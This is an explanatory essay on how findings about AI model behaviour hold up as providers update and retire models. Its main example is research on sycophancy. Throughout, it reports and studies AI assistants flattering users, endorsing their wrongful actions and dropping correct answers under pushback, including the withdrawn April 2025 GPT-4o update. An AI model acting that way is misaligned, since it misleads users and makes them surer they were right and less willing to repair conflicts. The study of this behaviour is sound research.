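# How research on AI model behaviour can stay valid when models change every few months

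## How AI models are trained, updated and withdrawn

Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to agree with, flatter or give in to a user instead of being accurate or using good judgement. Suppose a user asks an AI assistant whether 91 is prime, and the assistant correctly says no, because 7 times 13 is 91. The user replies, "I'm fairly sure it's prime," and the assistant apologises and agrees.

Researchers measure how often assistants change their answers by running many test exchanges with a model and counting the changes. But companies replace these models every few months. By the time a study has been designed, run, written up and peer reviewed, the provider has often moved its users to a newer model and sometimes withdrawn the old one. How useful the study remains depends partly on what changes when a company replaces a model, which is hard to judge without knowing how models are made.

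### From base model to assistant

An assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini runs on a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces a continuation piece by piece. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts to set how strongly each part of the network affects the others.

Developers start with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each next token (a word or a fragment of one) in an enormous body of text. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability the model assigns to the tokens that actually came next. The result is a base model, which is good at continuing text but unreliable at answering questions. If a user types in the question about 91, a base model may answer it or may add nine more questions in the style of a school worksheet, since both are plausible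 continuations.

The later stages, together called post-training, turn the base model into an assistant. The first step is usually supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect conversations in which people or other models have written good replies, and train the model to predict those replies, much as it earlier learned to predict web pages. This teaches the model the format and tone of an assistant.

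Preference optimisation works from comparisons. The model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a rater, who may be a person or another AI model, picks the better one. In the classic version of the method, developers use these choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives every answer a score *r*. They fit the scores so that the gap between two answers predicts the rater's choice:

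P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance that the rater picks A, and a two-point lead for A means about 88%. Developers then adjust the assistant so that its answers score highly, with a penalty for changing it too much from how it was before this stage. Some newer methods adjust the weights directly from the comparisons, without a reward model. Either way, the model becomes more likely to give the kinds of answers raters chose, including answers that agree with the rater if raters tend to choose those.

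In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and an algorithm raises the probability of the kinds of attempt that earn a high reward. The classic form of preference optimisation uses this technique, with the reward model supplying the reward. When reinforcement learning is a separate stage, it now often bases the reward on automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests or a mathematics answer is correct. Developers repeat and mix these stages in ways that differ between companies and between models. They then pick one version, test it and release it in their own apps and through an API, the interface by which other software sends requests to the model. Most behavioural studies of commercial models use the API.

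### Checkpoints, snapshots and lineages

Developers regularly save a model's weights during training, which produces many versions of the model. Each saved version is called a checkpoint, and most checkpoints never leave the company.

A snapshot is a dated, fixed version of a model that a provider offers under its own identifier, such as gpt-4o-2024-05-13. According to OpenAI's documentation page *Chat Latest*, snapshots are meant to keep "performance and behavior" consistent. Providers also offer aliases, which are names they can switch from one snapshot to another.

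Aliases and fixed snapshots are easy to confuse because a name without a date can be either. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 was an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that model, whereas claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed snapshot. A methods section that gives only the undated name therefore identifies the exact snapshot tested for claude-sonnet-4-6 but not for claude-sonnet-4-5.

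A lineage is the path from a base model through later training stages to a released model. Two releases can share a base model and differ only in post-training, or they can come from different base models. The version number does not show which is the case, and companies often do not disclose it. This makes it harder to judge whether a result from one release applies to the next, because behaviours that arose in pretraining and behaviours that arose in post-training may survive different changes.

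### What can change, and under what name

Version turnover, the replacement of models by updates and successors, takes three forms, and they leave a researcher in quite different positions.

A provider can change a model without announcing it or changing the model's name, and outsiders can then detect the change only from the model's behaviour. Some providers rule this out in writing. Anthropic promises in its documentation that neither the weights nor the configuration behind an existing identifier will change. Google is less definite, describing its stable models as ones that "usually don't change". Digital Matters' *How to Pin AI Model Versions So Your CMS Plugins Keep Working* (2026), a trade-press comparison of three providers' naming rules as of October 2026, found that OpenAI's pages for the GPT-6 models list a single identifier with no dated snapshot and do not mention whether the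 model behind it can change. A researcher who wants to rule out such a change therefore has no published promise from OpenAI to cite, though this is not evidence that OpenAI makes such changes.

A provider can also put a new snapshot behind an existing name and announce the change. OpenAI does this routinely with the alias chat-latest, which follows the model in ChatGPT, and Google switches its "latest" aliases with each release after two weeks' notice by email. The announcement may contain very little detail. Willison (2025) observed that the release notes for OpenAI's March 2025 update to GPT-4o came to a single tweet. API users could at first access the new version only through an alias, with a dated snapshot to follow some weeks later. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew within days because it made the model too flattering, also arrived under an unchanged name.

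Lastly, a provider can release a successor under a new name. This is the most visible form of turnover, and it has become fast. Google released four versions of its Flash model, 3.5 to 3.8, between 19 May and 2 September 2026.

A provider can also serve a new model under its predecessor's name. Since 8 October 2026 Google has automatically sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and requests for 3.5 Flash to 3.6 Flash. A list of retirement dates on the Japanese site oaoage, *AI モデルの廃止・停止日の一覧（OpenAI・Claude・Gemini）*, gives 1 December 2026 as the date from which requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro go to 3.8 Flash. After such a switch, a research team's script for the old model will keep running and store the new model's answers under the old model's name. Google documents the change, but researchers who don't read the documentation will not notice it. An error message would be safer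 for research, and Anthropic returns one when it receives a request for a retired model.

A user may see different behaviour even when the weights are fixed, because the weights are only part of what produces an answer. In a chat app, the provider puts a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before every conversation, and adding a line to it can make the assistant blunter or more accommodating. Providers also change the tools available to a model. OpenAI's *Model release notes* record that the company removed canvas, a shared editing space, from two GPT-5.5 models in ChatGPT. An app may also route a question to one of several models without the user choosing. Anthropic says it can change its API's request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic while the weights stay the same, and acknowledges that such updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour.

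The settings researchers can control also change. Many studies set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, to zero to make answers more repeatable. Google deprecated this setting in July 2026. Anthropic removed it from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026 (Anthropic, *Model deprecations*), and requests that include it now return an error. Researchers who want to repeat an older experiment on a current model may therefore have to change the procedure too.

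### Retirement and preservation

Providers withdraw old models because running them is expensive. Anthropic explains in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025) that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in line with their number. The dates below come from the providers' own pages, including OpenAI's list of deprecations and Google's list for its cloud service, except for the end date of the first GPT-4o snapshot, which comes from Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026). For OpenAI and Anthropic models, the start date is the one in the snapshot's identifier.

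| Model | Start | End of API access | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, first snapshot | 13 May 2024 | 23 October 2026 | 29 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, first version | 24 May 2024 | 24 May 2025 | 12 months |
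| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | 8 October 2026 (requests rerouted) | 8 weeks |

Models typically last a year or somewhat more. Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* reports that the company has historically deprecated most of its models about a year after release. Chat apps can drop a model sooner. OpenAI removed its o3 model from ChatGPT in August 2026 but kept it on the API until December.

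Researchers get little warning of a model's retirement compared with the time a study takes. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, three for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews, with an exception for safety or legal compliance. But its own table shows only three months for the two remaining GPT-4o snapshots and for GPT-4.1, with notice on 14 October 2026 and shutdown on 14 January 2027. Anthropic gives at least 60 days. An earlier version of its policy, *Model Deprecations*, promised at least six months, along with a guaranteed availability date at least a year after launch. A team that learns of a retirement 60 days ahead can perhaps run one last set of tests, but it can hardly add a new control condition if a reviewer asks for one half a year later.

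Developers may keep a model's weights after withdrawing it. Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, and hopes to make past models available again at some point. It acknowledges that, until then, researchers lose access for ongoing and comparative studies. The one exception so far is Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired in January 2026. Paying users can still use it and others can apply for API access, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, but the company makes no such promise for its other models. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown, on terms negotiated with its sales staff.

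GPT-4o left ChatGPT in February 2026, and the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that supporters were still campaigning for it eight months later. One of them proposed that OpenAI publish the weights as an archive and keep the training data and methods private. The campaigners mostly miss a companion, but the proposal would suit researchers just as well, because anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run it for as long as suitable hardware and software exist, whatever the developer does. This is already true of open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for download.

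### How quickly scientists move on

Retirement dates show how long a model can be used. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) measured how long scientists actually use one, based on 62 language models and 108,514 papers that cite the publications introducing them. Many papers mention a model only as background, so Trišović had another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, read each citing sentence with its surrounding text and decide whether the cited model had been used to produce the paper's results. Background mentions and help with writing did not count. That left 22,504 papers as adopters. When checked against a hand-labelled sample, the classifier wrongly marked 6% of the background sentences as use and found only 58% of the sentences that did report use. Trišović argues that the misses matter less, because they lower a model's count in every year without much altering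 the shape of its curve.

Trišović fitted a quadratic curve to each model's yearly counts to estimate its time to peak and its lifespan. Time to peak is the age at which use of the model is highest, and lifespan is how long use stays above half of that peak. Of the 62 models, 57 showed a clear rise and fall. With each later release year, the time to peak was 27% shorter and the lifespan 23% shorter. When Trišović fitted one curve to all the models from each release year, the age at the peak fell from 4.0 years for 2019 models to 3.4 for 2020, 2.9 for 2021, 2.0 for 2022 and 1.5 for 2023.

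Some of this shortening could come from the method. The data stop at the end of 2025, so a model from 2023 cannot show a peak at age four. Trišović left out models whose use was still rising, and found that the trend held, though slightly weaker, when only models with a longer record were counted. Still, a model from 2023 supplies at most three yearly counts, and a quadratic curve can pass exactly through any three points, so the fit for a single recent model cannot be tested. The direction of the trend looks solid, but the exact rate for the newest models is less certain.

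In Trišović's data, a model's year of release was a far better predictor of how long scientists used it than whether its weights were open, which made little difference. Providers cannot withdraw an open-weight model from people who have already downloaded it, so retirement can hardly be the main reason scientists stop using a model. The data fit the simpler explanation that scientists switch when a better model comes out, but do not prove it.

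The study measures the use of models in science, not whether findings about them stay valid. A result can remain true of a model that nobody runs any more, and it may also hold for the model's successors. But researchers who test an assistant for sycophancy can expect most readers to have moved to a newer one by the time they see the results, which leaves open whether those results apply to the model they now use.

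## What a finding about model behaviour can be about

Whether a result from an old model applies to a newer one depends on what the researchers concluded from it. A team that tests one chatbot may draw a conclusion about that chatbot, its users, its maker's products or AI in general. The chatbot's retirement affects some of these conclusions much more than others. The target of a finding is what the researchers claim it applies to.

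*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models' replies to thousands of requests for personal advice with advice from people. One of the models was the 20 November 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o. According to the paper's 2025 preprint, 91% of the GPT-4o replies that took a clear position endorsed what the user had done or planned to do, compared with 39% of the human replies that took a position. Researchers could turn this result into six different claims.

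| Target | The result restated |
|---|---|
| One snapshot | GPT-4o's snapshot of 20 November 2024 endorsed the user in 91% of the advice replies that took a position. |
| A product line | OpenAI's models endorse users' actions more readily than human advisers do. |
| A training method | Training a model on people's preferences makes it endorse users' actions more readily. |
| Current models as a class | AI assistants endorse users' actions more readily than human advisers do. |
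| Mere possibility | A model trained in the ordinary way can side with the user in nine out of ten replies that take a position. |
| The effect on people | People whose actions an AI endorses become surer that they were right. |

The 91% figure is enough to support the claims about the snapshot and about mere possibility. The other claims need more evidence. The claim about people also needs a different kind of experiment, because counting a model's replies doesn't measure anything about the people who read them.

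### What supports each claim and what would defeat it

To support a claim about one snapshot of a model, researchers need enough test exchanges with that exact version, under recorded settings. Results from later models don't refute the claim, because it isn't about them. It fails if someone repeats the test on the same snapshot, while it is still available, and gets a clearly different result, or if someone finds a mistake in the original test.

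Such a claim may also hold for a model's API but not for its chat app, even in the week of the test. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compared replies from models' chat interfaces with replies from the same companies' APIs and found different levels of sycophancy. One of its tests used 1,000 pairs of posts that describe the same conflict from opposite sides, so a model that tells both posters they are not at fault must be siding with whoever is asking.

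Researchers need to run the same test on several successive versions to support a claim about a product line, and the claim can still fail with the next release. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports an example from the system card of Claude Opus 5.5, the document in which Anthropic describes its tests of the model. On an automated audit scored from 1 to 10, where lower means less sycophantic, Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and its predecessor Opus 5 averaged 1.77, over roughly 4,000 test investigations each. These averages, reported without confidence intervals, show that one version scored slightly better than another, but they are weak evidence that Claude models are becoming less sycophantic.

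Claims about a training method are harder to establish, because one model's behaviour does not show how it would have behaved with different training. In a letter to *Science* quoted by Simanaitis (2026), Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University called sycophancy "a predictable by-product of reinforcement signals". Testing this claim requires models that differ in those signals and in as little else as possible. The claim fails if the same training does not make other base models sycophantic. A new assistant that rarely flatters would not refute the claim, since the developer may have changed the training or added a countermeasure.

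A claim about current models as a class needs a varied sample of models. For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent 54 models from eight companies 60 standard opening messages, each describing a decision and which way the user was leaning. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and the researchers found no significant trend among models released since 2024. This is good evidence for the class as it stood in May 2026, the date of the paper. But the set of current models changes each month, so new releases can make the claim false even if the researchers made no mistake. How many releases it takes depends on whether the claim is about all models, most models or the average.

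An existence claim states only that something is possible, so it needs just one well-documented case. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 shows that a commercial model can become so flattering that its developer takes it back. Later models without the fault would not change that. The claim fails only if the original observation was wrong or the case was not what it seemed. For instance, someone might cite the update as proof that sycophancy can arise by accident. This fits OpenAI's explanation that it had focused too heavily on short-term user feedback. But according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, the former Microsoft manager Mikhail Parakhin said that developers had trained in sycophancy deliberately, after users reacted badly to honest assessments of their personality. If that was true of this update, the case would still show that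 a model can be too flattering, but not that this can happen by accident.

Existence claims stay valid as models change because they require only that a behaviour occurred at least once. They can refute a developer's assurance that standard training never produces a certain behaviour, but they don't show how common the behaviour is.

A claim about how a behaviour affects people needs an experiment that randomly assigns people to replies with or without that behaviour. The claim fails if the experiment does not replicate, or if people start to react differently. It can still hold after the model is replaced, as long as the new model's replies are similar in the ways that matter.

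### How often models take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues made claims about both models and people, and these two parts of their study stay valid for different lengths of time. In the first part, they measured what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions, perspective or self-image. Earlier tests had mostly checked whether models agreed with false statements. Social sycophancy is harder to detect because it can occur even when the model contradicts the user. For example, if a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model answers "You did what's right for you", the model disagrees with the user's statement but affirms their actions.

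The team tested 11 models on three sets of prompts:

- 3,027 open-ended requests for advice, each paired with an answer from a newspaper-style columnist or a highly rated answer from Reddit
- 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people ask whether they were in the wrong, all chosen because the community had decided that they were
- 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature

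On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* explains that this figure covers the advice questions and the Reddit posts together. The results for the advice questions show that the 49% is a difference in percentage points. The models endorsed the user in about 87% of the replies that took a position, compared with 39% for humans, which is 48 points higher and more than double the human rate.

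On the Reddit posts, the models cleared the poster in 51% of cases when asked only for a verdict and in 56% when allowed to answer freely. The human figure was 0% because the researchers had selected only posts where the community judged the poster to be in the wrong. Individual models differed widely, with The Decoder reporting 18% for Gemini and 79% for Qwen. On the harmful actions, the models endorsed the user in 47% of the replies that took a position.

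Many replies took no clear position. The researchers used GPT-4o to sort the replies to the advice questions and the harmful actions into explicit endorsement, explicit disapproval, implicit endorsement and neutral. Human annotators agreed well on the explicit categories but poorly on the other two, so the researchers left those two out of the main results. On the advice questions, this removed 57% to 86% of replies, depending on the model.

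The choice affects comparisons between versions. GPT-4o and GPT-5 both score about 91% on the main measure. But according to counts in the preprint, GPT-5 explicitly endorsed the user in 39% of all its advice replies, compared with 19% for GPT-4o and 12% for humans. GPT-5 took a position more often, so it would have explicitly endorsed a user asking for advice about twice as often as GPT-4o. Most models exceed the human rate under either count, but two of the smaller ones, Mistral-7B and Qwen, do not when all replies are counted.

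The human baseline is open to dispute too. Cheng and colleagues, replying to Meng's letter in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), accept that any single human baseline is an imperfect comparison, because people use AI as an adviser, an editor and an assistant, roles that call for different amounts of agreement. They had chosen strangers with no stake in the conflict, and they leave open whether close friends would side with the user more or less often. They also tried online crowdworkers as an alternative baseline and got similar results.

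None of this undermines the broad conclusion that these models sided with users much more than strangers did, but that conclusion applies only to the models tested. The researchers ran the tests between March and August 2025, and the paper appeared in *Science* in March 2026. OpenAI is about to withdraw GPT-5, the newest model in the sample, from its API. The average also depends on which models were included. Three of the 11 came from Meta and two from Mistral, and a sample weighted by how many people use each model could have given a different figure. Anyone who wants to know how often today's assistants endorse their users has to rerun the test, and repeat it for the next generation.

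### What endorsement does to people

The second part of the study consists of three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. Preregistration means the researchers published their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict adapted from Reddit. In one such conflict, a man tells his family about his wife's pregnancy at his brother's house, three weeks after the brother's wife had a miscarriage. Participants then read one of two replies. The sycophantic reply was GPT-4o's own, and told the man that he was not in the wrong and that sharing joyful news is natural. For the other, the researchers had GPT-4o argue the opposite, following the human commenters' reasoning. One experiment also varied whether the reply's tone was warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants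 believed a person or an AI had written it.

In the third experiment, participants described a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight turns. A system prompt told the model to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. Afterwards participants rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, make amends or change. The table gives the difference the sycophantic version made, with 95% confidence intervals.

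| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone varied | 804 | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) |
| Imagined conflict, stated author varied | 801 | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

In relative terms, belief in being right rose by 62%, 43% and 25%, and willingness to repair fell by 28%, 21% and 10%. The effects were smallest in the live chat, which comes closest to ordinary use. In an exploratory analysis of letters that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the sycophantic one. Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, and in the tone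 experiment and the live chat they were 13% more willing to use the model again.

These numbers compare people who were told they were right with people who were told they were wrong, so they do not show how much of the difference came from the praise and how much from the criticism. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that participants often read neutral replies as approval. Other researchers have managed to include one. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared a sycophantic AI with one designed to present several perspectives without taking sides, and found that the sycophantic AI made dealing with other people less satisfying over time.

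Conlon and Schwardmann compared AI advice with no advice. Their 1,510 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with a stranger or how much to save. They first said which way they were leaning. Then they either decided straight away or chatted first, with an ordinary model or with one told to help them feel confident in their leaning. The ordinary model was sycophantic, in that 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet it brought the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together than no chat did. With the more sycophantic model, this benefit shrank to 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

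So sycophancy pushed people in the direction that Cheng and colleagues would predict, but even the more sycophantic AI did not leave them more extreme than no AI. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had expected ordinary AI advice to drive people's choices apart. The two studies are compatible, since a family quarrel can threaten someone's self-image in a way that a decision about savings does not, and Conlon and Schwardmann say the effects may be worse in such domains. The claim of Cheng and colleagues is therefore best supported as a comparison between two kinds of AI: people in a conflict become surer of themselves after consulting one that endorses them than after consulting one that criticises them. Cheng and colleagues' experiments did not test whether people would have done better to consult no AI.

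### Would replies from a newer model have the same effect?

Every reply in Cheng and colleagues' experiments came from GPT-4o, so the experiments could not show directly that the choice of model makes no difference. Their design still gives a strong reason to think it makes none. Participants in the imagined conflicts read fixed texts, which researchers could show to new participants in any year without running a model. Neither a warmer tone nor a different stated author significantly changed how the replies affected participants' judgements. If it makes no detectable difference whether people think a human or an AI wrote the words, it would be odd if it mattered that GPT-4o wrote them.

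Experiments with other models support the same conclusion. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje and colleagues, 2025), 3,285 people discussed politics with chatbots built on four language models. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and disagreeable chatbots did the reverse. Conlon and Schwardmann randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o or the newer GPT-5.2. The ordinary version of GPT-5.2 moved people away from their leanings slightly more than GPT-4o did, but the difference was not consistently significant.

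This reasoning applies to newer models only if they are sycophantic in the same way, and they may not be. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a paper on prompting models to reason about ethics, ran older sycophancy tests on newer models, including GPT-5.4 nano and Claude Sonnet 4.6. These tests check behaviour such as whether a model retracts its answer under pushback or accepts a false premise. The sycophancy rate was 0% in 22 of 24 comparisons. But on a test of social sycophancy, 80% of replies to an ordinary step-by-step prompt validated the user, compared with 30% of human answers. That test had only ten prompts, so the exact rates mean little, but it suggests that a model can stop giving in on facts and still tell people that their feelings and choices are fine. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), citing earlier research, notes that the effects of an AI's agreement depend on the task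 and on how the AI expresses it.

It would help to know which part of a sycophantic reply influences people. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices best, followed by agreement and then flattery. Rathje and colleagues likewise traced the change in people's attitudes to a one-sided presentation of facts, and their enjoyment to validation. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, the sycophantic model mentioned the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies.

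These results suggest that leaving out the other side matters more than paying compliments. A developer could remove the compliments from its next model and still keep most of the effect. To judge whether the experimental results apply to that model, researchers can check how often its replies include the other side, which is much cheaper than recruiting another 800 people.

Users may also change. After years of flattery from chatbots, people might learn to discount it, as they discount advertisements. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a warning could have a similar effect in the short term. All 2,610 participants talked to the same sycophantic version of GPT-4o about a real conflict, and some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning lowered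 their trust in the chatbot's morality by 0.18 standard deviations but had no detectable effect on how right they felt or on their willingness to make amends.

The warnings may still have had a small benefit. The confidence intervals include reductions of up to 0.2 standard deviations in people's belief in being right, and the researchers had set 0.15 in advance as the smallest effect they cared about. A banner is also a poor substitute for long experience. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than less frequent users did. This is consistent with users learning to allow for sycophancy, but frequent users may differ from other people in many ways.

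People can learn to discount flattery only if they notice it, and the evidence suggests they may not. According to Stanford, participants in Cheng and colleagues' study described the sycophantic and critical AIs as objective at the same rate. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites research that users are unlikely to notice sycophancy. Testing whether people adapt will require experiments with new participants, but the release of a new model is no particular reason to run them.

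### Rankings and shared behaviour

In *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting* (2026), the computer scientist Ehud Reiter argues that tables ranking models are obsolete by the time anyone reads them, and that few readers care whether an old version of GPT beat an old version of Gemini. He thinks it is more useful to report the best score in a group, because it shows how close a problem is to being solved. He thinks it is most useful to report a failure that every tested model shares, since it may point to a limitation of the technology.

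Reiter's example is a trial in which members of the public used an AI to work out what might be wrong in a medical scenario. Users of GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 42 to 54% of cases, and users of Command R+ in 34 to 40%. Reiter considers that difference uninteresting, because it does not show that GPT-5.4 will beat Command A. But a control group without AI did better than either, at 55 to 67%, and all the models did much better when they received the scenario directly than when a person described it to them. The models had the medical knowledge but failed to get the relevant facts from people. He expects such insights to last much longer than scores.

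*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) had seven models judge Reddit disputes independently, then compared those judgements with what the models told the user. Llama 3.3 changed its verdict in the user's favour in 46% of the cases where it had judged the user wrong, GPT-5 in 41% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 28%. That ranking will soon be out of date, but all seven models shifted towards the user significantly more often than against them, which suggests a cause that is not specific to any one company.

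Reiter is right about most ranking tables, but he is too quick to treat shared behaviour as durable. Models from the same period are not independent, because their developers use similar data and training methods. A fault they all share may come from an industry practice, and can disappear from all of them when that practice changes. For example, earlier assistants were well known for giving up correct answers under pressure, but the newer models in *Narration-of-Thought* hardly showed this fault.

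He also distinguishes quantitative results, which he expects to expire within months, from qualitative ones. But how long a finding lasts depends more on what it describes than on whether it is a number. Cheng and colleagues' effect sizes are quantitative and could hold for years, because they describe people. A single new model could falsify the qualitative claim that "all current models are sycophantic".

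Even a ranking can contain a result that stays useful after the models are replaced. Gemini 1.5 Flash judged the poster not at fault in only 18% of the Reddit cases, compared with an average of 51%. Its rank above Qwen no longer matters, but its score is still evidence that a commercial assistant in 2025 could side with users far less than its competitors did. The evidence would be stronger if the same test had also included posters whom the community judged not at fault, because a model that blamed everyone would have scored 0%.

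## Why findings lose validity over time

Social media researchers had to deal with a fast-changing subject before AI researchers did. During the 2020 US presidential election campaign, Meta and 17 outside academics ran experiments on Facebook and Instagram. In one, some users saw posts in chronological order instead of an order chosen by an algorithm. In the summer of 2021, Instagram made its feed much more algorithmic to compete with TikTok. The results came out in 2023. In *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, the political scientist Kevin Munger calls the study "already historical" and points out that nobody can repeat it, because Facebook and Instagram have changed so much since 2020.

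Some years earlier, Munger (2019), in *Knowledge Decays*, had treated this as a problem of temporal validity, the degree to which a finding from one time holds at a later time. Social scientists already worried about external validity, or whether a result from one place or group of people holds for another. Temporal validity is the same question about a future setting. It arises for every finding, because people can only apply a finding after the study is over. Munger argues that it used to matter little because researchers learned new things faster than old results went out of date, but that this is no longer true of research on online behaviour. In a later conference paper, *Temporal Validity*, he simulated how social scientists build up knowledge, using 32,000 randomised experiments that a media firm had run between 2013 and 2015, and concluded that temporal validity was "a first-order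 problem".

### Carrying a result from one setting to another

Munger starts from a method that the economists Hotz, Imbens and Mortimer published in 2005 for predicting how well a job-training programme would work in a new location. Each person has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is what they would earn with training, and Y(0) is what they would earn without it. X is the set of characteristics researchers recorded, such as age and schooling. D is 0 for people in the location where the experiment took place and 1 for people in the new location.

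The method assumes, first of all, that there are no unmeasured differences between the towns that affect the outcomes:

D ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1)) | X

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the vertical bar means "among people with the same". The assumption is that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, those in the new town have the same prospects as those in the old one, both with training and without it. This fails if, for example, the new town has a factory that hires anyone with a certificate and the researchers recorded nothing about local employers.

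It also assumes overlap:

δ < Pr(D = 1 | X = x) < 1 − δ, for some δ > 0 and every x

In words, a person with any given characteristics has at least a small chance, δ, of coming from each town. If the experiment included nobody over 60, the probability that someone over 60 comes from the new town is 1, and the experiment contains no direct evidence about how training affects people that age.

If both assumptions hold, researchers can work out the effect for each group of people in the old town, then average those effects, weighted by each group's share of the new town's population. Suppose training raises weekly earnings by £20 for people who left school early and by £50 for graduates. In an old town with equal numbers of each, the average effect is £35. In a new town where three quarters of people left school early and the rest are graduates, it should be 0.75 × £20 + 0.25 × £50 = £27.50.

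The method also requires the same treatment in both towns. A programme that teaches welding in one town and typing in the other is two programmes. Likewise, a chatbot that gives compliments and one that leaves out the other side of an argument are different treatments, even if researchers call both sycophantic.

Results from one site can be a poor guide to other sites even when researchers have plenty of data. Munger cites work by Allcott, who had ten trials of the same intervention, covering 508,000 households, with detailed information about them. The error from applying the results to other sites was still about ten times the standard error of the original estimates. Dehejia, Pop-Eleches and Samii had more success. They used census data from 166 combinations of country and year to study how the sex of a couple's first two children affects whether they have more. With data from over 50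 combinations, their predictions for other countries and years were generally unbiased.

### Why the future breaks the overlap

When a study lacks overlap with another place, researchers can collect more data there, but they cannot collect data from the future. Munger argues that new characteristics keep appearing that no earlier study could have included, so the future always violates the overlap assumption, however much past data researchers have.

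His main example is censorship. Governments used to get favourable coverage by censoring the media. This stopped working once enough people had internet access and phones with cameras, as they did by the time of the Arab Spring. Every earlier observation came from a world without smartphones, so if D = 1 now stands for the later period, Pr(D = 1 | smartphones are common) = 1, which breaks the overlap assumption. Another thousand observations from the 1990s would not have helped, because smartphones would have been absent from all of them.

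The research on family size has the same weakness. Munger points out that if a country strictly enforced a limit of two children, the sex of the first two could not affect whether couples had a third. A model based only on data from places without such a limit would still predict an effect.

He compares this to Bertrand Russell's story of a chicken that concludes from long experience that the farmer's visits bring food. The farmer then comes to kill it on Christmas Day, a day the chicken had never experienced before.

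### What knowledge of a mechanism can add

Munger returned to the argument in 2023. *Gnostic notes on temporal validity* (Jang, Offer-Westort and colleagues, 2024) quotes the core of Munger's argument as a contradiction between three statements: external validity requires knowledge of the target setting, the target of a prediction is in the future, and nobody can know the future.

They reply that researchers can reasonably make assumptions about the future, because researchers already make assumptions about everything else. Even a randomised experiment needs some. To define the effect of a treatment, researchers usually assume that one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome and that the treatment has no hidden variations. They also give the example of a light switch, which people are confident will turn off the light tomorrow, both because they have used switches before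 and because they understand the mechanism and know that it works the same way in ordinary circumstances.

Jang and colleagues add that knowledge can be useful even when an exact effect does not carry over. They borrow an example from Herbert Simon, who read the germ theory of disease as advice to look for a microorganism. Many diseases have other causes, but the advice still helps doctors decide where to look.

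The two sides are closer than they seem. Munger himself wrote in 2019 that theory is the only recourse in truly new settings, and that researchers need to adjust only for characteristics that affect the outcome. If every new characteristic counted, the change of date alone would remove the overlap between past and future settings, and nobody could use past experience to predict even what a light switch will do. Whether a new characteristic matters depends on the mechanism that produces the outcome, so learning why farmers keep chickens would have helped the chicken more than another hundred feedings.

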